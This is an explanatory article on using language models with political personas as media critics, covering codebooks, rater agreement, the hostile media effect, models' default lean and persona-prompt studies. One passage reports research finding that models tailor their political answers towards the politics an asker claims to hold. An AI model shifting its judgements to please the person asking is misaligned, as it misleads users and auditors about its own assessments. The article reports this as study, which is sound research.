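# Political personas in language models used as media critics: how they change judgements, how to test them, and how they can produce a false finding of bias

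## What a model with a political persona is asked to do

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Its operator can make it a media critic with a political persona by instructing it to judge news articles as a conservative, a socialist or a centrist would. Its verdict depends on the article, the model and the instruction, and someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell how much each contributed.

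Take a fictional news item:

> The city council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to cap yearly rent increases at 3 per cent. Tenants who had packed the chamber cheered. "My kids can finish school here," said Dana Ruiz, a nurse who rents on the east side. The Property Owners' Association called the cap a mistake and said it may sue.

Suppose a model receives this item three times, each time under a different instruction. The verdicts here are fictional too.

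| Instruction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "You are a conservative media critic. Is this article biased, and towards which side?" | Biased to the left. The tenant gets a name, a job and children. The owners get one sentence and none of their reasons. Nothing on what caps do to the supply of flats. |
| "You are a progressive media critic. Is this article biased, and towards which side?" | Biased to the right. The item leaves out how far rents had risen before the vote and gives the owners' lobby the last word. |
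| "Is this article biased, and towards which side?" | Slight lean to the left. Both sides appear, but only the tenants get a direct quotation. |

Each instruction is a system prompt, the standing text that an operator gives a model before any user message. People who read the output often never see it. The system prompt affects the output without changing the model, because the model computes each next word from all the text so far. The same article therefore leads to a different continuation when different words precede it. A fixed instruction is a system prompt that stays the same, word for word, across many articles. If the wording changed between articles, a difference between two verdicts might come only from the phrasing.

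The words "you are a conservative media critic" tell the model to adopt a political persona, which is an identity with a political outlook. The no-persona baseline is the output from the same model, task and text without those words. Slant is a systematic tilt towards one political side, in a text or in a critic's verdicts. Showing that a critic is slanted requires verdicts on several articles, since one verdict on one rent story cannot establish a systematic tilt.

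### Three jobs behind one question

An operator who asks a conservative persona "Is this article biased?" could want any of three things, and the instruction in the table doesn't specify which.

The operator may want the article judged by stated criteria, such as a rule to flag any item that quotes only one side of a dispute. (A full written set of such rules, with definitions and examples, is a codebook.) The rent item quotes a tenant and paraphrases the owners, so the rule has to specify whether a paraphrase counts. Once it does, the correct label is the one that careful people reach when they apply the rule, and it should be the same for a conservative and a socialist. If the persona changes the label, either the rule is vague or the critic has made a mistake. Models can come close to people at this job. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026),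 five models scored television segments for partisanship, and their scores accounted for roughly 75 to 84 per cent of the variation in the average human score.

The operator may instead want to know how conservatives would react. The correct answer then depends on what those readers would say. If 70 of 100 conservative readers would call the rent item biased to the left, a model that predicts this is right, even if the readers are wrong about the item. A model in this role is a simulated reader, and only comparison with real readers can show whether it works. Intuition is a poor substitute for that comparison. The human participants in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) rated politically neutral headlines as the most accurate, followed by headlines that suited their own side and then the other side's. A simulated partisan that rated its own side's headlines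 highest would therefore be wrong, even though it would sound convincing.

A model asked to make the conservative case against the rent item is acting as an advocate. It should find the best objections a conservative could raise, and it isn't expected to report that there are none. The item's failure to mention housing supply is a decent objection. The omissions the model lists have to be real, and people on that side should recognise the case as theirs. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to that recognition, though for answers to political questions and not for media criticism. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated model answers on 20 contested issues, and the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Answers that GPT 5.4 wrote from the conservative side scored 0.74 among people on that side of the issue and 0.48 among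 their opponents. For answers from the liberal side, the scores were 0.75 and 0.47. So a model can write a case that its side approves of, but approval scores don't measure whether a given article deserves the criticism.

A result that is useful for one of these jobs can mislead when it is used for another. Suppose the conservative critic flags 80 of 100 articles from one newspaper. Its detection rate, the share of texts it flags, rightly or wrongly, is 80 per cent. That rate is unsurprising if the model was acting as an advocate, because it was asked to find fault. It may be accurate as a forecast of conservative opinion. But it is very weak evidence about the newspaper itself until someone shows that people applying the same criteria would flag about as many articles. The persona alone can also change the rate. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that left-wing personas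 on a small model flagged more posts as hate speech than right-wing personas did, whichever political group the posts attacked.

### Why slant has no simple ground truth

We can call a measurement wrong only if we have a standard to compare it with. Nobody has found one for slant, partly because people use the word to mean different things. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023), a review that began with 3,140 papers, still describes media bias as loosely defined. One scheme it lists separates, roughly, gatekeeping bias (which stories run), coverage bias (how much room each side gets) and statement bias (what the wording favours). The rent item could be worded fairly and still give one side too much room.

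A more basic objection is that neutrality has no agreed definition. In statistics, bias is the distance between an estimate and the truth, so political bias should be the distance from neutrality. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that political bias therefore cannot have an agreed definition either. Defining neutrality as equal space does not solve the problem, because an article that gives equal space to a well-supported claim and a baseless one misleads its readers. *The Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes this form of bias as hard to identify because the article looks balanced.

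Some questions about the rent story still have factual answers, such as whether the vote was 7–4 and whether the owners were quoted directly. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) separates factual tasks like these from evaluative ones, such as judging tone and framing. On factual tasks, disagreement between raters is mostly error that better guidelines can reduce. On evaluative tasks, it follows the raters' politics and social position, so a majority label favours whichever group dominates the pool. Sirotkina's data are ratings of political images, but the argument also applies to the rent story. If thirty tenants and ten landlords rated its tone, the majority label would reflect the tenants' view.

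Researchers make do with stand-ins, such as trained experts. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2022) had eight trained annotators label 1,700 sentences from US news that crowd workers had already labelled for biased wording. By majority vote, the experts marked 44 per cent as biased and the crowd 60 per cent. These rates alone don't show which group had the better threshold. The experts did agree with one another more than the crowd workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 against 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even 0.39 is modest for people with training and weekly discussions. Experience seems to help. The two most experienced annotators in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reached 0.61 when they marked biased words.

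A related measure for two raters, Cohen's kappa, makes it easier to see why chance needs subtracting:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two critics each flag 90 of 100 articles and give the same verdict on 82. Two critics who each flagged 90 per cent of articles at random would also agree on 82 on average (81 that both flag and 1 that both pass), so kappa is 0. If each critic flags only 50 and they still agree on 82, chance agreement is 50 and kappa is 0.64. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), three researchers who labelled news texts about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict using written guidelines reached 0.65 to 0.68. A high kappa means that the raters apply the same standard, but that standard may be a bad one.

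Outlet ratings take less work to use, because somebody else has already done the rating. AllSides (2026), a company that rates news sources, combines the views of trained reviewers with those of ordinary people across the political spectrum. Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) defines the left–right axis by the positions of current US elected officials, so the same article could get a different score if the parties' positions shift. Media Bias/Fact Check, another rater, concedes that there is "no universally accepted scientific formula" for measuring political bias. Ratings also describe an outlet's output as a whole rather than single articles, so a newspaper rated right-wing could still have printed the rent item.

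The remaining option is to ask readers. Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, recruited 749 online judges to classify 10,502 political articles from 15 major US outlets by topic and ideological position. The mix of readers matters as much as their number. In AllSides' *Spectrum News Blind Bias Surveys 2021–2024* (2024), participants placed themselves in one of five groups from left to right, and the company adjusted for group size so that the largest group would not dominate the results. Stray and colleagues apply the same idea when they define the neutral answer as the one that both sides approve of equally, at the highest level of approval where equality is possible. In their data, answers with a short paragraph from each side came close, with approval of 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. However, both sides can approve of an answer that is false.

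### The hostile media effect

People who take sides in a conflict tend to see news coverage as biased against their own side, even when their opponents see the same coverage as biased the other way. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) tested it with American network reports on how far Israel was responsible for the September 1982 massacre, in which militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. They showed 36 minutes of these reports to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 called themselves pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. The students then rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) through 5 (fair) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour). Pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students 6.7.

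Two mechanisms seem to produce this effect. One is that partisans judge coverage by different standards. Someone who believes that the facts overwhelmingly favour one side will find an even-handed report unfair. The other is that partisans perceive different content. Pro-Arab students reported that 42 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 26 per cent unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57 per cent. The gap in perceived bias remained when the psychologists controlled statistically for perceived content, so the difference in standards had a separate effect. In both camps, students who rated themselves as better informed saw more hostility. The effect may also require strong feeling, since the team's earlier attempts with lukewarm Carter and Reagan supporters had found no general effect.

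Coverage that angers both sides can still be unfair, and Vallone and colleagues did not conclude from the anger that the coverage they studied was fair. They had no measure of objective fairness. The neutral students' average rating of 3.8 could not serve as one, because the better-informed neutrals gave ratings midway between the two camps and only the less-informed ones sided with the pro-Israeli view.

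Because of this effect, the more accurately a persona predicts how committed partisans would judge an article, the less useful its verdict is as a measurement of the text. A simulated conservative that reproduced the effect faithfully would find left-wing bias in a fair article, and a simulated progressive would find right-wing bias, much like the two critics of the rent story.

### The lean of a model without a persona

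A model without a persona still has a default lean, which is the political direction of its answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured this lean by putting 30 political questions to 24 models and having 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, which gave 180,126 judgements. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). In one example, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty on grounds of fairness and the value of life, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people rated the answer as left-leaning (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025).

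The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance, without retraining them. People saw less tilt in the new answers, especially Republicans, and rated their quality higher. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex", so some of the improvement probably came from hedging. Hedging suits a question about values better than one with a factual answer, and Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea".

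How far a model leans depends on the release and on how the lean is measured. OpenAI's models came out furthest left in the results that Harrison describes. *AI's Political Architecture*, by Hall, reports that xAI's Grok was furthest left in a later run on models available in late summer 2025. Stray and colleagues measured approval instead of perceived slant. They found that conservatives and liberals approved of a later Grok almost equally (0.60 and 0.61), while GPT 5.4 was well to the left of it (0.60 and 0.72). The Washington Post sorted answers by the arguments they contained. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, against 40 per cent for Grok 4.3 and 7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

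The lean also shifts with who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. By default, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent. These claims described the asker and gave the model no persona, so an operator who mentions a conservative readership in the system prompt may shift the critic's judgements without assigning it a persona.

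A model's lean in answering questions also does not predict the errors it makes when it judges news. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, whereas one might expect a left-leaning model to treat the left as its centre and see them as right-wing. The models also recognised 19.2 per cent of far-left content but only 2.0 per cent of far-right content. The baseline verdict that the rent item leans slightly left could likewise be a misreading of a neutral article. It can serve as the starting point for measuring how far a persona moves the model, but it needs checking against human labels like any other verdict.

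## Deciding between a persona and written criteria

A model needs a political persona to forecast or argue a conservative's view, but not to judge articles by stated criteria. Many real requests, such as "Is this newspaper fair to landlords?", could be handled either way. A codebook with rules about who gets quoted and whose reasons appear would produce a claim about the newspaper. If the model instead adopted the persona of a landlord's ally, the result would be a claim about how that kind of reader sees the newspaper.

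### How a codebook critic works

*The Media Bias Detector* describes a large-scale codebook critic run by a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The system's data start in January 2024 with ten news sites, and by 2025 it covered 21. Five times a day it records each site's homepage and picks out the most prominent stories by their position, headline size and pictures. It removes adverts and stray mentions of the publisher, then sends the text to OpenAI's GPT-4o or the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, with a separate prompt for each kind of label.

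None of the prompts contains a political persona. In the prompt for political lean, the model is told to judge whether the article supports the "viewpoints, politicians, or policies" of the Democrats or the Republicans. The model writes a short paragraph of reasons before it gives a whole number from −5 (strong support for Democrats) to 5 (strong support for Republicans), so the reasons can shape the number. Reviewers can also use the reasons to see where a label went wrong.

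Most of the other prompts ask for something narrower. The table lists the main labels and how often human reviewers accepted them.

| What the model labels | Possible labels | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Article: topic and subtopic | 36 topics, 194 subtopics | 86.5% and 83.1% |
| Article: type | News report, analysis, opinion | 90.7% |
| Article: tone | −5 to 5 | 78.0% agreed, 15.3% somewhat agreed |
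| Article: political lean | −5 to 5 | 73.3% agreed, 12.7% somewhat agreed |
| Sentence: type | Fact, opinion, borderline, quote, other | 88.7% |
| Sentence: tone | Positive, negative, neutral | 97.0% |
| Sentence: party referred to | Democrats, Republicans, both, neither | 90.3% |

Acceptance was lowest for lean, which takes the most political judgement. For single sentences, the researchers ask only which party the sentence refers to and don't label its lean, because those ratings looked unreliable.

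Suppose we ran these prompts on the fictional rent item. A further prompt that extracts quotations should return one from Dana Ruiz, a nurse, and none from the owners' association. A conservative and a socialist could both confirm that. The lean score is harder to predict, because the model might associate rent caps with Democrats and give the item −1 or −2 even though it endorses nobody.

The acceptance rates for lean and tone come from three doctoral students in communication, who read 50 articles chosen to cover the whole range of both scales. They saw the model's explanation before they judged it, and people tend to favour an answer they have already been shown. The researchers chose this design because users of their website are in the same position, but they concede that independent labelling would have been more rigorous. The guidelines also included sample articles with GPT's labels,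 so that the students could adjust to its reasoning. The 73 per cent rate for lean therefore measures how often informed readers found the model's account reasonable. They might have agreed with it less often if they had first labelled the articles themselves.

The Detector's researchers look for differences between labels and give no article or outlet a bias score. Duncan Watts, who leads the lab, said at the launch that the goal was "not to adjudicate what is true or even who is more biased", as Scheffler (2024) reported. The researchers found, for example, that headlines lean slightly more Republican than the articles beneath them. That comparison doesn't require a definition of neutrality, since the model labelled both with nearly the same prompt. It could still mislead if the model labels short texts differently from long ones, but headlines and articles had about the same average tone,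 which counts against that explanation.

### Eight features of partisan television

A codebook breaks slant into parts, which may not capture all of the overall impression. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Watts and others, November 2026) tested how much they capture. The researchers cut 408,464 episodes, broadcast between 2013 and 2025 by six US stations (Fox News, MSNBC, CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC), into segments of about 800 words. GPT-4o scored the segments of 10,000 episodes from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative) and explained each score in under 30 words. The researchers then trained a smaller network on these scores to label the remaining episodes.

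The researchers then read the explanations and drew eight recurring features from them. Six concern the parties: a segment can support, criticise or blame either side. The other two are inflammatory language and a focus on facts. GPT-4o marked each feature as present or absent, under an instruction that a single mention was not enough. A linear regression then gave a weight to each feature:

score = 50.4 + 17.1 (supports Republican views) + 8.6 (criticises Democratic views) + 6.8 (blames Democrats) − 10.4 (supports Democratic views) − 8.2 (criticises Republican views) − 9.1 (blames Republicans) + 1.2 (inflammatory language) − 0.01 (focus on facts)

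Each bracket counts as 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A segment that supports Republican views and criticises Democratic ones, with no other feature, scores about 76. On segments not used to fit the regression, the eight features explained 73 per cent of the variance in the scores. A neural network using the whole transcript explained 80 per cent, so the answers to eight yes-or-no questions hold most of the information in the overall score.

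They also show whether a station leans more by supporting one party's views or by criticising the other's, which a single score can't. Fox News supported Republican views in 69.8 per cent of its segments and criticised Democratic views in 61.6 per cent. MSNBC criticised Republican views more often than it supported Democratic ones, in 52.5 per cent of segments compared with 39.3 per cent.

The figure of 73 per cent is partly circular, because GPT-4o supplied the scores, the feature labels and the explanations that suggested the features. The researchers therefore had three trained assistants label 250 segments independently. On a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, the assistants scored 0.88 with one another and the model scored 0.87 with them. The researchers then refitted the regression, using the human labels to correct the model's. The features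 explained about 85 per cent of the variance, against 76 per cent with the model's labels on the same segments. So the link between the features and the overall score doesn't depend on GPT-4o's labels being consistent with one another. But the 250 segments covered the whole range from liberal to conservative, and high agreement is easier to reach on such a sample than on an ordinary evening of mild news.

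The researchers also repeated the work on the 10,000 episodes with Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-v3.1, which earlier studies had described as differing in political lean. All four reproduced the main patterns, including the finding that Fox News is further to the right than MSNBC is to the left. However, compared with GPT-4o's scores, Grok's were more extreme in both directions, Gemini's were closer to the middle and Llama's were modestly further left. A ranking of stations therefore depends less on the choice of model than a single episode's score does.

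The human labels show a left–right difference in what GPT-4o missed. It found 79 per cent of the segments that the assistants had marked as supporting Republican views, but only 62 per cent of those marked as supporting Democratic views. It also found 75 per cent of the attacks on Democratic views, but only 61 per cent of the attacks on Republican ones. Part of the gap between Fox News and MSNBC on these features could therefore come from the labelling. The regression weights also suggest this. With the model's labels, a segment that supports one side and criticises the other scores 76 if it favours Republicans and 32 if it favours Democrats. With the corrected weights, the scores are about 77 and 24, which are almost equally far from 50. However, the corrected weights have wide margins of error and are based on the same 250 segments as the miss rates, so they are not independent evidence.

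### How well models label news without a persona

Other tests of models without personas produced much worse results. Sakhawat and colleagues asked 26 models to place 1,063 news articles on a scale from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right). The prompt gave no criteria and told the models not to explain their answers. They compared the answers with labels from Ground News, a news aggregator that combines the ratings of AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check. The article counts below are approximate because some models gave no usable answer for some articles.

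| Rating of the outlet | Articles | Correct labels | Average error, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 3 | 19.2% | 1.31 |
| Left | 55 | 42.4% | 1.01 |
| Lean left | 311 | 31.4% | 0.88 |
| Centre | 353 | 47.6% | 0.69 |
| Lean right | 175 | 19.9% | 1.11 |
| Right | 130 | 25.5% | 1.61 |
| Far right | 28 | 2.1% | 1.88 |

Overall, the models matched the rating about 34 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for a critic that always answered "centre". An exact match is a strict measure when there are seven categories, and the average errors show that many wrong answers were off by only about one category. Even so, the models are too inaccurate to justify publishing a verdict on a single article.

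The contrast between far-left and far-right content is the most striking in the table but also the least reliable, since the far-left row has only three articles. The rows with more articles show a similar asymmetry. Models matched 42.4 per cent of left ratings but 25.5 per cent of right ratings, and they did better on outlets that lean left than on outlets that lean right. Of the 26 models, 24 placed articles to the left of the outlet's rating on average, and the mean shift across models was about a quarter of a step.

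Some of these may not be errors, because the ratings describe outlets, not single articles. If a right-wing newspaper prints a plain report on a storm, a model that labels the report centrist is correct about the article but is scored as wrong. Such mismatches would lower measured accuracy for both left-wing and right-wing outlets. They would produce the asymmetry only if the right-wing outlets in the sample ran more plain reports, or had ratings further from what their articles contain. The audit can't distinguish these possibilities from a fault in the models.

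Labels for individual articles avoid this problem. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) used 9,830 articles that AllSides experts had labelled left, centre or right. Its measure was macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each category and averages the results; a perfect score is 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 50 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 55 when told only to act as a classifier of political bias in US politics. GPT-4o-mini reached 72 after further training on labelled articles (fine-tuning).

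Chatterjee also examined what drives the labels. Llama first scored how favourably each article treated topics such as Donald Trump or healthcare. Chatterjee then estimated how far more favourable treatment of a topic moved the ideology label, holding the treatment of other topics constant. With left, centre and right coded as 0, 1 and 2, a rise of one standard deviation in favourable treatment of Trump moved the experts' labels 0.043 to the right, Llama's 0.106 and the fine-tuned model's 0.045. Across the partisan topics, models without fine-tuning usually got the direction right but exaggerated the effect two- to threefold. They seem to rely too heavily on a shortcut, labelling an article right-wing because it praises a Republican.

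Llama produced both the sentiment scores and one set of ideology labels, which could inflate its own figure. But GPT-4o-mini, which did not score sentiment, also exaggerated before fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, Llama was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini but exaggerated more. An operator who checks only the share of correct labels could therefore miss a critic that treats all praise of a politician as slant.

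The studies don't show that written criteria made the television labels good or that their absence made the others bad. None of them ran a bare prompt and a full codebook on the same articles, and the prompt behind the television scores gave hardly more guidance than the one Sakhawat and colleagues used. The texts and benchmarks also differed. The television team compared its model with people who had read the same long, often strongly partisan transcripts, whereas the audit supplied a headline and a lead paragraph and compared the answer with a rating of the whole outlet. The case for a codebook is that people can inspect and correct it. Operators would have to test it on their own texts to find out whether it also improves accuracy.

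Criteria can also apply to a whole outlet. Sakhawat and colleagues mention expert-informed prompts as a possible remedy and cite Mujahid and colleagues (2025), who used the methods of human fact-checkers to profile news outlets for factuality and bias. This approach can help assess a newspaper's overall record, but not whether a particular story was fair.

### What a persona adds and what it costs

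A codebook can identify only the problems its writers thought to include. *The Media Bias Detector* acknowledges that its system can't detect false balance, in which an article treats unequal claims equally. Such an article could score 0 for lean. The system can compare which facts different outlets report about the same event, but it has no label for what a single article left out. Both fictional critics of the rent item complained of omissions. An editor can check objections like these against the story before it runs, and they are useful even if few real conservatives or progressives would raise them.

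Personas can also keep a disagreement visible. If tenants and landlords read the tone of an article on rent control differently, a single lean score hides the disagreement, and an average of their ratings may match neither group's view. Two opposed personas at least present both readings, so a reader can ask which complaints depend on the text and which depend on a prior view of rent control.

The disadvantage of a persona is that nobody can check its verdict just by reading the article. Anyone can check a codebook critic's finding that the article never quotes the owners directly. But if a conservative persona's verdict is that the article "feels hostile to owners", this could be a good forecast of conservative opinion, a caricature of it, or the model's default lean expressed in conservative vocabulary. Telling these apart requires a comparison with real conservatives' judgements. A persona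 critic is also harder to correct. When a codebook produces a bad label, its author can tighten a definition and run the critic again. A persona prompt has no definition of "conservative" to tighten, and adding one starts to turn the persona into a codebook.

An operator can get some of the benefit without this drawback by using personas to draft the criteria. A conservative and a progressive critic each list objections to a few dozen articles. People then discard the objections that are false or that they can't state as a general rule, and turn the rest into definitions. For example, the objection "The tenant gets a name and the owners don't" becomes a count of named sources on each side. A model without a persona then applies the finished codebook. The television researchers similarly built their eight features from the model's free-form explanations, though they used no personas.

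### The choices inside a codebook

A codebook can look impartial simply because it is written down. *The Media Bias Detector* defines lean so that support for a party's viewpoints counts as support for the party, and this affects some of its sample labels. GPT-4o gave a Fox News interview with the beach volleyball player Kerri Walsh Jennings a lean of 3 towards the Republicans because the interview stressed patriotism. The model's explanation also cited Fox's conservative reputation, so the outlet's name had evidently remained in the text after the clean-up. A Guardian column condemning racist riots in Britain received −5, the strongest possible support for Democrats, although it concerned another country's politics. One of the doctoral students noticed that some non-political stories had also received a lean.

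These labels follow from a decision to measure every article against two American parties and to count shared values as support, so they aren't simply mistakes. Someone who thinks that patriotism or opposition to racism belongs to no party would write a different definition and get different labels. The guidelines for the human reviewers used the same standard. One worked example gave −3 to a story about a utility that had broken a promise to stop burning coal, on the grounds that environmental concerns match Democratic values. Because the reviewers had learned this standard, their agreement with the model would not show that the standard was sound.

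A codebook doesn't remove the default lean either, since the model still has to decide what counts as support or criticism. The Pennsylvania researchers gave GPT-4o its own explanations for 50 articles that it had scored between −1 and 1, and asked for the common themes. It described the articles as neutral to slightly critical of prominent Republicans. Perhaps the model's zero point is to the left of where most Americans would put it, or perhaps straightforward reporting on Republicans' court cases and internal disputes in 2024 was bound to be unflattering. We can't tell which from the labels alone.

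Narrower questions leave less room for a model's political lean to affect its answers, because counting quotations takes less judgement than rating sympathy. Comparing two outlets under the same prompt also helps if the model errs equally on both, but this isn't guaranteed, as GPT-4o's uneven misses in the television study show. Repeating the labelling with another company's model can reveal labels that depend on one company's product. *The Media Bias Detector* used only OpenAI models and lists this as a limitation. Even five models that agree may share a lean, and the human raters may share it too. The television researchers raise this possibility about their own research assistants.

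### A rule for choosing

A codebook without a persona suits questions that a conservative and a socialist ought to answer the same way. A persona suits questions about what some group would think or argue, with the verdict presented as a claim about that group. When it isn't clear which kind a question is, two people with opposed politics can each label a few dozen articles using a draft codebook. If their labels agree once any unclear wording is fixed, the codebook is enough. If they still disagree, a persona can't settle who is right, but two opposed personas may help to show what the disagreement is about.

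## Writing the persona instruction and seeing how far it moves the model

An operator who uses a persona also has to decide what sort of conservative or socialist the model should be. The label "conservative media critic" leaves that to the model. A longer description gives the operator more control, but each added detail can also change the verdict, even one the operator thought was harmless.

### Describing the partisan

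Researchers have described personas with labels, biographies, lists of values and statements of belief, often in combination. The table shows an example of each for a conservative critic of the fictional rent item. Each would come before the question "Is this article biased, and towards which side?"

| Form | Sample instruction |
|---|---|
| Label | "You are a conservative media critic." |
| Biography | "You are Tom Hale, a right-leaning American from Ohio. You grew up above your parents' hardware shop and took up politics when the city raised property taxes. You trust talk radio more than the newspapers." |
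| List of values | "You are a reader with these values. Property rights: very important. Tradition: important. Equal incomes: not important." |
| Belief statements | "You believe that people should be free to set the price of what they own. You believe that regulation often hurts the people it is meant to help." |

A label such as "conservative" is short and easy to keep fixed, but the model fills it in with whatever it associates with the word. An operator in London who has a rural Tory in mind could get the persona of an American talk-radio host.

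A biography makes the persona more specific. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) includes a template for political biographies of about 100 words. The template has slots for a name, party, home, upbringing, career, the event that drew the person into politics, core beliefs, a private doubt and trusted news sources. The last slot is risky for a media critic, because naming the outlets a persona trusts supplies part of the verdict before the model has read the article.

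Value lists can come from real people. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), each persona describes one respondent to a European survey, giving their country, nine facts about their circumstances and their answers on 21 personal values. Values may predict opinions better than demographics do. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports smaller errors in simulated survey answers when the persona described values than when it gave attributes such as age, gender and education. This favours using value lists to simulate a reader, although answering a survey is a different task from judging news.

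Anyone can read belief statements and dispute them, but they are hard to balance. The Republican in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) believes in "individual liberty, free markets, and limited government". The matching Democrat believes in social justice, environmental protection and government programmes for the disadvantaged. Both descriptions are fair enough, but one lists principles and the other mostly lists causes. If only one of two opposed personas has a belief that bears on rent, their verdicts on the rent item may differ for that reason alone. The beliefs should also be more general than the articles, because telling a persona that rent caps are harmful settles part of the argument in advance.

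### Answering as a partisan or about one

All four samples tell the model to answer as a conservative. The operator could instead ask it to predict a conservative's judgement: "Think of a conservative who reads the local news. Would this person call the article biased, and towards which side?" *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) separates these formats and adds a mock interview, in which one speaker states an identity and the model continues in that speaker's voice. Researchers also write personas in the first person, according to *Whose Personae?* (2025). A model used as a media critic may read "I am a conservative" as a description of the user instead of the persona it should adopt.

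Asking the model to report about a conservative seems the natural choice for forecasting reactions, since it can then answer that many conservatives would object and some wouldn't. A model meant to advocate for conservatives should speak as a conservative. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, included both formats when they tested three rewordings of a persona prompt on seven models. They used 20,000 invented personas and the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents between −10 and 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Depending on the model, the rewordings moved the average position by 0.1 to 0.5 points on the economic axis and by 0.2 to 1.5 on the social one. These figures average over all three rewordings, so they don't isolate the difference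 between speaking as a persona and reporting about one.

### Twelve personas and seven models

The content of a persona can move a model much further. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words, mostly as second-person belief statements. The personas are economically left, economically right, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, with three strengths of each, from moderate to extreme. The extreme economic leftist, for example, regards all wealth as structural theft.

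In May 2026 the researchers gave these personas to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model rated 70 political statements on a five-label scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", ten times under each persona and ten times with no persona. This produced 63,700 answers (7 models × 13 conditions × 70 statements × 10 repetitions). The researchers converted the answers into scores from 0 to 100 on four axes. They concentrated on the economic axis, where 100 is furthest left, and the society axis, where 100 is most progressive and 0 most traditional.

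Their main measure is dispersion, the average distance between a model's position with a persona and its position without one:

D = (1/12) × Σ √[(E<sub>c</sub> − E<sub>0</sub>)² + (S<sub>c</sub> − S<sub>0</sub>)²]

E<sub>c</sub> and S<sub>c</sub> are the model's economic and society scores under persona c, averaged over the ten repeats. E<sub>0</sub> and S<sub>0</sub> are its scores without a persona, and the sum runs over the 12 personas. If a persona moves a model from 60 to 20 on the economic axis and from 70 to 40 on the society axis, the distance is √(40² + 30²) = 50. D is the average of the 12 personas' distances.

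The seven models' dispersions ranged from 24.0 (DeepSeek v3.1) to 33.3 (Kimi K2), but the margins of error overlap too much to rank neighbouring models. A neutral persona of 228 words moved DeepSeek's model by only 3.9 points, while the four extreme personas moved it by 37.8 on average, so prompt length doesn't explain the movement.

The models hardly ever refused. After one retry, ten answers in the main data were still missing, and six of those were refusals. But the prompt demanded a label, which could have suppressed some refusals. The researchers therefore gave DeepSeek's model an option to refuse under three extreme personas, and it did so 5 times out of 420 (1.2 per cent). They didn't run this check on the other six models. They also found that their software had been recording unreadable answers as neutral. Correcting this changed the main averages by at most 0.124 points, but a similar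 fault in a media critic could turn a refusal into a verdict of "unbiased".

### What the variance shares mean

Bućan and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the persona and how much from the choice of model. On the economic axis, the persona accounted for 88 per cent of the variance and the model for 2.5 per cent. On the society axis, the persona accounted for 93 per cent and the model for 0.7 per cent.

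Shares like these depend heavily on which personas go into the experiment. Take two fictional models that are always four points apart:

| | Strong left persona | Mild left persona | Mild right persona | Strong right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 52 | 48 | 20 |
| Model B | 84 | 56 | 52 | 24 |

Suppose an experiment uses only the strong personas. The average score is 82 under the left persona and 22 under the right one. Both are 30 points from the overall average of 52, so the variance due to the persona is 30² = 900. The models average 50 and 54, each 2 points from 52, so the variance due to the model is 2² = 4. The persona's share is 900/904, or 99.6 per cent. If the same models are given only the mild personas, the variance due to the persona is also 4, so the persona and the model each account for 50 per cent.

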